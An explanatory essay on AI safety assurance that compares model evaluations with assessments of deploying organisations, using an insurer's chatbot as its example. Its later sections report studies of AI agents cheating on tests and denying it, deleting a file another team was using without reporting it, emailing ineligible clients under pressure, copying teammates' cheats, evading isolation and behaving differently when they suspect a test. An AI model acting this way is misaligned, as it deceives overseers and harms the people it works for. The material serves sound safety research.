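# Assessing the deploying organisation or the model: where the evidence for AI safety assurance points

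## Model, system and organisation: what an assessor can examine

AI safety assurance means showing, with evidence that other people can check, that a use of artificial intelligence is acceptably safe. For general-purpose AI such as chatbots, most of that evidence so far comes from tests of models. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output; a language model takes in text and produces more text. People almost always use a model as part of a system, which also includes the software, instructions, permissions and filters around it. An organisation deploys the system and has to deal with the results. An assessor who wants to know whether people will come to harm can examine the model, the system or the organisation, and will find different evidence in each.

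### The insurer's chatbot

A developer is the organisation that trains a model. A deployer is the organisation that puts a model to use, whether it trained the model or bought access to it. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the example of an insurance company whose customers use a chatbot that runs on GPT-5. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5, is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the customers are the users. OpenAI also builds the chatbot software in this example, but the insurer still counts as the deployer, presumably because the service is the insurer's.

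The model may be the same one that thousands of other businesses use, but the system is specific to this insurer. It might include a standing instruction to discuss only the insurer's own policies, policy documents for the chatbot to search, a filter for abusive language, and permission to read a customer's claim but not to change it. The organisation is the claims department, the complaints desk, the manager who signed the contract with the developer, and whoever can switch the chatbot off.

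US insurance regulators, who agree common standards through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), make much the same distinction in their documents. NAIC (2023), a template bulletin for states to send to their licensed insurers, addressed decisions about consumers that AI makes or supports. The regulators have since drafted a questionnaire to find out what insurers do. The August 2026 draft, in the papers of NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), separately defines an "AI Model" (a component that learns from data), an "AI System" (the machine-based system that produces the output) and an "AIS Program" (the insurer's own controls and processes). An earlier draft used the phrase "AI System Model" without defining it, and the American Council of Life Insurers objected that this left it unclear whether insurers should report on models, systems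 or both.

Twelve states tried out the questionnaire during 2026, and the regulators planned to adopt a final version that autumn. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the questionnaire is a common way for examiners to gather evidence, not a certification, a rating or a new law.

Risk can change considerably while the model stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI developers, lists the settings that matter: the standing instructions, the filters, the sources a system searches, the tools it can use, its memory, and the thresholds at which monitoring raises an alarm. The NAIC minutes record an example that Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, gave the regulators. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models,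 set leading models some multistep cyberattack exercises. When it raised their computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), performance improved by 59% with no retraining. Imsirovic concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment.

### When the developer is also the deployer

A developer that deploys its own model fills both roles. Hoffmann's example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI both develops and deploys, while the people who chat with it are the users. In internal deployment, a developer uses its own models for its own work, often before release. The company's staff are then the users, and outsiders may not know the system exists. Brundage and colleagues count internal use as deployment like any other, and warn that a developer's internal tools can have broader permissions than its public product. An assessor who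 found the public chatbot well controlled would have learned little about those tools.

In the insurer's case, the evidence is split between two companies. The developer knows how it trained the model and when it plans to replace it, while the insurer knows what customers ask and how a wrong answer harms them. Imsirovic told the regulators that a supplier's update can change a system's behaviour even when the insurer changes nothing, and that insurers can struggle to get contracts that give them notice of updates or a right to test. A developer that deploys its own model does not have to negotiate for notice or testing rights, but it also has no outside customer, such as the insurer, that might ask difficult questions.

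A deployer can also become a developer. Brundage and colleagues treat a company as a developer if it significantly extends a model's capabilities, for instance by training it further or connecting it to new tools. An insurer that extended a bought model this much would take on some of the developer's work, and presumably some of the testing.

### Assurance of what?

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence others can check, that something is acceptably safe. That something is the unit of assurance: a model, a system or an organisation. A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, run under set conditions. An organisational assessment is an examination of a deployer's people, procedures, records and decisions. (Usage varies. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for both.)

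People make mistakes when they treat evidence about one unit as proof about another. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. It means treating a part, such as a single component tested in isolation, as enough to judge the risk of the whole system and organisation. Suppose the developer reports that its model answers 99% of insurance questions correctly, and the insurer's board concludes that the chatbot is safe. The test result is accurate, but the board is wrong because the model was given the right policy documents in the test, while the insurer's chatbot searches documents that are two years out of date.

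Conversely, an assessor who examines only the organisation can miss flaws in the model. An insurer with faultless procedures may be running a model with a flaw that no insurer has the means to find. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited that model.

Engineers in aviation, healthcare and other safety-critical fields use safety cases, which can help to assess the units separately. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, sketch one for AI with separate modules for the general-purpose model and the wider system. The model's module covers its capabilities and guardrails, and draws mostly on tests. The system's module has to cover the hazards of the particular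 use and controls such as monitoring and human oversight. For the insurer, that means stating who reads the chatbot's answers and what that person can do about a bad one.

### Four things the insurer has to be able to do

Suppose the chatbot starts wrongly telling customers that their home insurance covers flood damage. The number of people who rely on that answer depends on whether the organisation has competent staff, monitoring, a way to escalate problems, and the authority to stop or withdraw a system.

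Somebody at the insurer has to know flood cover well enough to see the error, and chatbots well enough to suspect that other customers have had the same answer. Training records are the obvious thing to request, but attendance is weak evidence of skill. An assessor could ask for the results of an exercise in which staff had to pick the wrong answers out of a batch. In the NAIC questionnaire, regulators ask how an insurer trains employees to use AI, what it prohibits, and whether it cut staff when it introduced a system. Insurance Journal's *NAIC Releases Highly Anticipated Draft Model Bulletin on Insurers’ AI Use* (2023) quotes a draft of the earlier bulletin, under which insurers would describe the qualifications and scope of authority of the key people. Workload matters as well, and Imsirovic wanted to know whether a human reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question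 a result.

Monitoring means watching a system in use for signs of harm, failure or misuse. The insurer could read a sample of conversations every day, set automatic alerts, and tag complaints that involve the chatbot. The evidence is the alert log and a record of what people did about each alert. Imsirovic considered a dashboard weak evidence if it never led to changes, and looked instead for a company that had adjusted a threshold, limited a model's use or added human review. An empty log is hard to interpret, because either the chatbot made no mistakes or nobody could have noticed them. The assessor can test this by adding a few known bad answers to the monitored conversations and seeing whether anyone reacts.

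When a call-centre worker hears from three customers in one morning about flood cover, escalation means passing that warning to someone with the authority to act on it. The draft bulletin that Insurance Journal quotes would have insurers identify their escalation procedures, but a written procedure may not be followed. Response times are better evidence. For each serious complaint in the past year, the assessor can check when it arrived, when it reached a person who could act, and when that person decided. The slowest cases deserve more attention than the average. The assessor should also ask how warnings reach the developer, which may be the only party able to correct the model.

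Whether the worker speaks up at all depends partly on safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. The organisation's safety management system consists of its documented procedures for finding, reducing and reviewing hazards. An assessor can read these procedures in an afternoon, but will find the culture much harder to observe from outside.

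Finally, somebody must be able to switch the chatbot off at any hour, without needing the sales department's agreement. The best evidence short of a real emergency is a rehearsed shutdown, with details of who ordered it, how long it took and where customers' questions went in the meantime. At the August meeting, Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, compared preparing for a shutdown to planning for the sudden loss of a key employee. For systems that act on their own, Imsirovic asked for a kill switch that returns the process to a safe state. More generally, he wanted at least one real example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process.

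Shutting down an AI system only helps if it happens before the damage is permanent. Gennady Stolyarov, a regulator from Nevada, contrasted a chatbot that gives a customer false information, which staff can correct, with an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of steps by itself) that permanently deletes an insurer's claims records to free up storage. Even a fast shutdown may come too late to save the records, so the insurer has to rely on backups and on the permissions it set in advance.

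Assessors should expect gaps in these records. Imsirovic told the regulators that he had not seen a great deal of documentation of insurers' AI procedures, and that most of what he heard came through conversation. When he asked about governance, insurers most often answered that a human is in the loop. AM Best has no formal process for collecting such data, so this is one analyst's impression, but it draws on regular contact with the companies.

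### What a model evaluation gives the same assessor

A model evaluation provides different evidence. According to McDermid and colleagues, developers' evaluation programmes typically include tests on tasks meant to resemble real use, red teaming (experts attacking the model to find its weaknesses), field tests under controlled conditions, and studies of long-term impact. From these the insurer's assessor might learn how often the model's answers contain invented facts, how easily a hostile user can get the model to break its rules, and which subjects it handles badly. In a separate part of the NAIC questionnaire, regulators ask for this kind of information about high-risk models: the version, the known limitations, the testing before deployment and the date of the last test.

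The insurer can get this evidence before any customer has used the chatbot. Another assessor can repeat the test, and every company that buys the model can use the developer's result. Testing can also reveal weaknesses that have not yet appeared in use, which training records and alert logs cannot.

The assessor gets no indication of how long a wrong answer would last, and the scores have no pass mark. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to break a model's safeguards can succeed tens of percent of the time, while traditional safety engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million hours or fewer. They decline to call the AI figure unacceptable on that basis alone, because acceptability depends on what the system is for. An insurer would be embarrassed if a customer tricked its chatbot into swearing, but it would have a serious problem if the same trick made the chatbot disclose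 another customer's medical claim. Whether the trick can do this more serious harm depends on the permissions the insurer gave the chatbot.

### Changing one thing at a time

A hypothetical example shows how the two kinds of evidence fit together. If the chatbot holds 10,000 conversations a week and misleads one customer in every 200, it misleads 50 people a week. An insurer that notices and withdraws it after one week has misled 50 people, compared with 500 if it takes ten weeks. The number misled is *n* × *p* × *t*, where *n* is conversations per week, *p* is the share that mislead and *t* is the number of weeks before someone stops it.

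If the model made half as many errors, the totals would fall to 25 and 250. With these figures, the slow insurer would gain far more from becoming fast than from buying the better model. But if the new model misled only one customer in 20,000, the slow insurer would mislead only five people in ten weeks, and its slowness would hardly matter. So how much the organisation matters depends on how good the model is, and vice versa. It also depends on how much real models and real insurers differ, which can't be worked out by arithmetic.

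In real cases, the insurer also has some influence over *p*, because it chose the model, wrote the instructions and decided which documents the chatbot would search. To make a fair comparison, an assessor has to estimate how much the harm would change if only the organisation changed, and how much it would change if only the model did. The assessor also has to state whether the system's settings count as part of the organisation or the model.

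## Is safety a property of the model or of its use?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether an AI model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. At the time, companies were investing heavily in attacking their own models before release, and governments were looking for a threshold of training computation above which a model is risky enough to regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor thought such efforts could achieve only limited results.

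### The argument from missing context

The essay is mainly about misuse. It starts from the claim that what makes a request harmful often lies outside the request. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment, may mention only an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click. An honest colleague could send the same words, since the danger is in the web page the link opens.

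The next premise is that the model often lacks the information to detect this danger. An attacker who wants a phishing email does not need to show the model the web page, and without it the request looks like one from a marketing department. The model therefore cannot refuse the attacker without also refusing honest customers, which would make it useless to them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work just as well when a person wrote the email.

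They find the same problem elsewhere. When a student asks for an essay, the model lacks the information to determine whether it is homework. Someone spreading disinformation could have a strictly truthful model summarise real news stories, then add the misleading context by hand. A would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask ordinary questions about synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain never to help.

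Attackers have since acted much as one would expect from the argument. Anthropic's *Disrupting AI espionage* describes a campaign in which attackers split their work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was helping a security firm with defensive testing.

The premise that the model lacks context is weaker than the premise that context matters, because somebody can check who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposed verifying users to supply that context. Its example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, which may be harmless or harmful depending on who asks and why. OpenAI now runs such schemes. Under *Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their identity and affiliation, and show that their research fits their institution's mission. OpenAI wants to distinguish "credible,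 well-governed life-sciences users" from people with no legitimate scientific need. Its cybersecurity scheme, launched in February 2026, requires individuals to pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

In the biology scheme, a developer partly assesses an organisation to decide what its model may do for that organisation. This helps with the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor identified, and does so outside the model, as they recommended. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warned against giving the model enough personal information to judge a user's intentions, because attackers could steal that information. An identity check avoids some of this risk, but it cannot show what a verified researcher will do with the answers.

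Their bioweapon example has proved only partly right. They expected misuse to be easier to spot afterwards than by judging each request as it arrives, because an account with hundreds of queries gives an analyst much more evidence. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that OpenAI reached a similar view. The company estimated that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained interaction with AI, so it looked for patterns of prolonged misuse instead of trying to block every risky question.

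But Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that the information was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* accepts that access to laboratories and materials is still a barrier, but not an absolute one. OpenAI also trains its models to handle requests that could serve good or bad ends. If the practical barriers fall, what the model can and will explain will matter more.

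### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and at other times on the system or the context of deployment. He thinks that choosing well takes skill and that blanket statements ruling out either option are unhelpful.

The exceptions in the original essay support him. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI-generated child sexual abuse material is wrong whatever the requester plans to do with it, so a model needs no context to refuse. They say the same about reproducing memorised copyrighted text. They also exclude from their argument the harm people suffer by relying on wrong answers, and agree that studying models makes sense there. The insurer's chatbot is an example. A customer who asks about flood cover has no bad intentions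 to detect, and a more accurate model could make fewer mistakes.

The essay originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception. A later correction accepts a reader's point that the model cannot know whether the subject consented. It adds that many developers refuse all requests for nude images, and that this is a worthwhile tradeoff. So a model can prevent misuse without understanding the context if society loses little when it refuses honest users too. Refusing to write any emails would fail this test, as would refusing every biology question, but refusing help with a few especially dangerous biological procedures might pass.

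Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend limits of this kind. They separate alignment, which often depends on context and people's preferences, from capability control, which sets hard limits that should hold even when someone tries to get round them. One of their methods is to control the training data. If a model has never learned how to do something dangerous, there is no need to judge why the user is asking. However, honest users also lose the ability, just as they do when a model refuses everyone.

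The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly deny that anyone can judge the safety of a use by examining the model alone, while O'Keefe says that changing the model can sometimes make a use safer. Both can be right, just as better brakes make a lorry safer even though nobody can tell from the brakes whether a particular journey is safe. The remaining dispute is about how much protection each kind of change can give, which varies from one harm to another.

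### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, call the two kinds of work upstream and downstream safety. Upstream safety concerns a general-purpose model's capabilities and safeguards, largely apart from any particular application, while downstream safety concerns a system in the setting where people will use it.

They give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers have to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are probably the maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. An upstream assessment of the robot would be the same for both sites, so neither site's manager could use it to decide which precaution to take.

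Engineers sometimes assess a component before they know where it will be used. A standard for cars allows this, but McDermid and colleagues say it is difficult in their experience. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that could drive a single wheel or a whole axle, and found that covering every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one real design. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

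Downstream engineers can still use upstream work to decide what to look for. Tests might show that a model performs worse on data unlike its training data. If a carmaker wants to move a self-driving system from France to Germany, its engineers can turn this general weakness into specific questions, such as whether the road signs differ, and whether signs that look the same also mean the same thing and are big enough for the car to detect from the same distance.

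This only works if the upstream claim specifies what it covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind said the argument applied to internal deployment. The reviewers could infer that employees might use the model, but not which teams, for what purposes or under what oversight. They also could not tell whether "model" included tools, long-term memory and guardrails. If a model cannot do something, the details of its deployment should matter less. But memory and tools can change what a model can do, so even a claim of inability needs to specify some of the context.

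Context can also be a reason to change the model. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and argues that engineers should study models within the organisations and activities around them. For many safety-critical uses, it suggests building a simpler system instead of using general-purpose AI. A deployer that followed this advice would improve its safety by choosing a different model.

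Narayanan and Kapoor expected their argument to apply less strongly to accidents than to misuse, but a simulation suggests that a deployer's choices can matter a great deal for accidents too. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) used a fictional Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff. An AI agent had to email quarterly updates only to existing clients who had consented to marketing and counted as professional investors, while a simulated manager complained six times that too few people were getting them. The agent's instructions included these criteria in 15 runs, but in another 15 they described its role only as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting.

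With the same model and the same pressure, the agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of the 15 runs with criteria and 13 of the 15 without. In the worst run it emailed 220 people, although only 14 in the database were eligible. (The paper's abstract gives 2 runs instead of 4, which seems to come from a milder version with three complaints.)

The result shows that instructions can matter while the model stays fixed. It does not support the claim in Voroshilov's subtitle that they matter more than the model, because the experiment barely varied the model. Only two runs used a second model, and neither included the criteria. Voroshilov also has a commercial interest in AI governance advice, and scored the breaches without a second person checking them.

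### Security or safety?

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) extends the argument to the leading developers' safety frameworks, in which a developer lists dangerous capabilities and commits to certain safeguards if a model reaches them. Singhal argues that this is security, which in computing means enforcing the system owner's policy. The international standard that Singhal uses defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and society's values determine what is tolerable. Locking a gun in a safe makes it secure, but whether people get shot also depends on laws, training and gun owners' habits.

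The "conscience" of the title is the judgement that developers train into a model through its data, people's rankings of its answers and written principles. The fallacy is believing that a system is safe because the model, its most visible component, has a conscience. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Singhal points out that a model has only the information it is given, so it cannot independently establish why a deployer wants its help or what other software will do with its output.

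Singhal considers the objection that the frameworks already cover deployment risks and assign responsibilities within the company. Singhal replies that the developer still chooses the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. This complaint is reasonable, but it is about who makes the judgement. An independent body could set thresholds for a model, and a deployer could just as easily judge its own safeguards. The complaint therefore supports outside assessment in general, but does not show that the assessor should start with the deployer.

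Another of Singhal's points supports testing models. In most institutions, an important decision passes through several people, who can catch each other's mistakes. But every copy of a model has the same flaws, so one flaw reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it.

Singhal accepts that safeguards on models are necessary, but leaves open how well they work. A company can't use any of these arguments to decide whether to spend its next pound on a better model or on better supervision, because that decision requires numbers and a way to combine them.

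### A formula for expected harm

In the flood-cover example, harm depended on how many weeks passed before someone withdrew the chatbot. For an agent that carries out separate tasks, it is easier to count the harmful actions that the organisation catches in time:

expected harms = tasks × rate of harmful actions × share the organisation fails to stop

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000,000 tasks. Model A acts harmfully once in 10,000 tasks, or 100 times in all, and Model B once in 100,000, or 10 times. A weak organisation stops half of these actions before they do damage, and a strong one stops 99%. These figures are invented, and how much real models differ would have to be measured separately.

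| | Weak organisation | Strong organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 harms | 1 harm |
| Model B | 5 harms | 0.1 harms |

On these figures, the strong organisation with the worse model does better than the weak organisation with the better model. As with the slow insurer, this result depends on the numbers chosen. Here the organisations differ by a factor of 50 in what they let through, while the models differ by a factor of only 10.

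### Why the organisation has no fixed share of the risk

The risk cannot be split into one share from the organisation and another from the model, because changing either one would prevent many of the same harms. With model A in the weak organisation, the company expects 50 harms. Changing only the model would prevent 45 and leave 5. Changing only the organisation would prevent 49 and leave 1. These reductions add up to 94, more than the original 50 harms. Making both changes would prevent 49.9.

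The sum is too high because it counts many of the harms twice. Of the 50 harms, an average of 44.1 would disappear with either the stronger organisation or the better model alone, so they cannot be attributed to just one of the two. Another 4.9 would disappear only with the stronger organisation and 0.9 only with the better model, while 0.1 would remain even with both.

One way to get a percentage is to average each change's contribution over the two possible orders. If the company changes the model first, the model accounts for 45 and the organisation for the remaining 4.9. If it changes the organisation first, the organisation accounts for 49 and the model for 0.9. The averages are 22.95 for the model and 26.95 for the organisation, or about 46% and 54% of the joint saving. Game theorists call this average a Shapley value.

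The calculation in effect splits the 44.1 disputed harms equally. Nothing about the harms requires an equal split, though it may seem fair. An analyst could just as correctly compare ratios. The better model divides the harms by 10 and the stronger organisation divides them by 50, so on a logarithmic scale the model gets 37% of the credit and the organisation gets 63%.

The percentages also depend on which models and organisations the analyst compares. If the weak organisation already stopped 90% of harmful actions, the average over both orders would give 50% each. A claim that organisations account for 54% of AI risk would therefore mean little without both the comparison and the rule for sharing the credit.

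A company deciding what to do next can manage without this percentage by comparing how many harms each available change would prevent from its current position, and what each would cost. With model A and a weak organisation, switching to the better model and strengthening the organisation would prevent nearly the same number of harms. Once the organisation is strong, the better model prevents only 0.9 more harms. An investigator dividing blame after an accident has a harder job, because there is no neutral way to calculate each share.

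### Where the formula breaks

The formula treats the rate of harmful actions as a property of the model, but the deployer's instructions also affect it, as in the Hong Kong simulation. Voroshilov also left the criteria out of the instructions and had software check each email before it was sent. The agent tried to email ineligible people between 2 and 12 times in each run, and the software blocked every attempt. An organisation can lower the rate by writing better instructions and stop a larger share of harmful actions by checking them first. An analyst who attributes the whole rate to the model will underestimate the organisation's contribution.

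The share of harm an organisation stops also depends on the kind of harm. Each of the agent's emails looked correct, so a compliance officer reading them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. To find the mistake, the officer would have had to compare the recipients with the list of eligible clients. An organisation that catches 99% of factual errors might catch hardly any mistakes of this kind.

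A more capable model may also be harder to supervise. Suppose model B acts harmfully less often than model A but hides it better, so that the strong organisation stops only 90% of its harmful actions instead of 99%. One harmful action then gets through, the same as with model A. If the organisation stopped only 80%, changing to model B would double the harm. In a 2026 risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic said that errors it had found did not pose significant safety risks at that level of capability, but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. An organisation's record with one model may therefore not carry over to the next.

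Organisations that use AI to supervise AI have a related problem. If the monitor has the same weaknesses as the model it monitors, it may miss the actions that the model gets wrong. McDermid and colleagues call this a common mode failure. They suggest that using a different model with different training data might avoid it, though supposedly different models may still share limitations if they were trained on the same data. A monitor's average success rate can therefore be misleading, because the analyst needs to know how often it catches the mistakes of the model it monitors.

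The formula also counts all harms equally. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, compares a robot that spills water in a laboratory with one that does so in the home of someone who needs assistance. A company can weight harms by severity, but this helps little if the worst outcome is permanent and very large. An expectation of 0.1 harms means roughly a one in ten chance that a harm occurs. That would be excellent for wrong answers about flood cover, which staff can correct, but very bad for the release of a pathogen.

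Some models have no single deployer, because the developer has openly released the weights (the numbers that training produced) and anyone with suitable computers can run the model. Suppose strong organisations use model A for 900,000 of the million tasks and weak organisations use it for the other 100,000. The expected number of harms would be 0.9 for the strong organisations and 5 for the weak ones, so a tenth of the use would cause about 85% of the harm. Someone who wants to do harm is worse than a weak organisation, since they will look for ways to raise the rate of harm and won't stop any of it.

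The developer cannot switch off copies that other people hold, so most of what it can do to the model has to happen before release. That strengthens O'Keefe's case for sometimes working on the model. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue instead that restricting a model delays attackers only briefly, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather strengthen defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. A screening company can stop a harm that the model's developer and deployer have both failed to prevent, but the formula has no term for such a company.

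## What tests of models show and miss

In the worked example of expected harm, model A acted harmfully ten times as often as model B, but that figure was invented. Model evaluations can supply real figures. A tester gives several models the same tasks and counts how often each one misbehaves. If the conditions are the same and the difference is too large to be chance, the model must be the cause. Customers' experience rarely allows such a comparison, because companies that choose different models also give them different work.

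### Hazards that every deployer inherits

Testers can find problems that a deployer would struggle to find alone. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes a study in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. Even a well-run company that asked one of these models whether it had followed the rules could easily have received a false answer.

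Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises for the security company Dreadnode. Under ordinary instructions, all but one cheated at least once, for instance by searching the web for a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. The models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. To find this out, Kouremetis had to audit 1,518 records covering three sets of instructions, which is more work than all but a few deployers would do before buying a model.

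### The Gray Swan tracker

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, which the company keeps private so that they stay out of models' training data. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI gets credit for a task by taking an improper shortcut.

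Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion. This resembles the Nevada regulator's example of an agent that deletes claims records.

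Gray Swan tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

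If the choice of model hardly mattered, 20 models in the same scenarios would cheat about equally often. Their rates differ by more than chance can explain. The margins of error are wide enough that models next to each other in the table might swap places, but even the top of the range for Claude Opus 5.5 (1.2% to 7.8%) is far below 62.8%.

The highest cheating rate is 78 times the lowest, but that ratio is less reliable than it looks because it compares the two extremes of 20 models and the lowest score is presumably based on very few cheats. A buyer choosing between Astra, Fable and Neon, all from November 2026, would see rates from 0.8% to 8.0%, the same tenfold difference as between models A and B. A deployer that only switched from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could expect about 70% less cheating on tasks like these.

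No single score can rank the models for every use. Gray Swan also tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test. An insurer whose agent reads strangers' emails might care more about prompt injection than about cheating, and only someone who knows the insurer's plans can decide which matters more.

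Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) noted wider doubts about the independence of evaluators as OpenAI and Anthropic expand their work with them.

### The same models under other conditions

A model's cheating rate depends on the test conditions, which a deployer can change. Kouremetis told the models to solve the exercises legitimately, then tried stricter instructions that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under the strictest instructions, and the instructions increased cheating in four models. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. A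 deployer that only blocked web searches might therefore see less cheating in its logs but miss some of what remained.

Removing opportunities to cheat can work better than forbidding cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that scores the work. Simple changes to the environment cut the rate of cheating by 88%, from roughly 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed just as many tasks. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, a low cheating rate on easy tasks is poor evidence of how a model will behave on a deployer's most difficult work, where the deployer may most want reassurance.

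Most tests also examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of the teammates who saw it cheated too. Labelling the cheat as rejected helped little, and most agents still copied it. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none.

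A deployer can act on Vaid's findings by deciding which agents see each other's work and whether rejected work stays visible. It may not be able to fully enforce those decisions, though. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

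Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that tests of single exchanges miss risks that build up over a long conversation or in an agent's stored memory. For example, a customer's false statement might enter an insurer's files and be treated as established fact weeks later. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common such failures are, but it gives assessors a good reason to test whole sequences of work with the deployer's intended memory settings.

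### Models that suspect a test

Another problem arises when a model notices that a test differs from real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

Suppose a tester runs a model 1,000 times and sees no misbehaviour. If the model behaves the same way in ordinary use, the tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the runs, and always behaves well when it suspects one, only the other 40 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. From those 40 runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 7% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test.

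A model can wonder whether it is in a test and still do what it would have done anyway, so assuming that every such suspicion changed its behaviour gives something close to the worst case. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), discusses a more direct measure. Anthropic looked for signs inside Mythos 5.2 that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of which way these choices went or how large the effect was. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

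Anthropic and AISI both found the earlier Claude Mythos 5 more aggressive than any other model they tested, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree on whether the improvement came from better training, which would help a deployer, or from awareness of being tested, which would not.

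Keeping test items private stops a model from memorising the answers, but training could still teach it to behave well whenever a situation resembles a test. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, thinks it is hard to tell whether this has happened. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the risk of more capable AI working against the people in charge of it.

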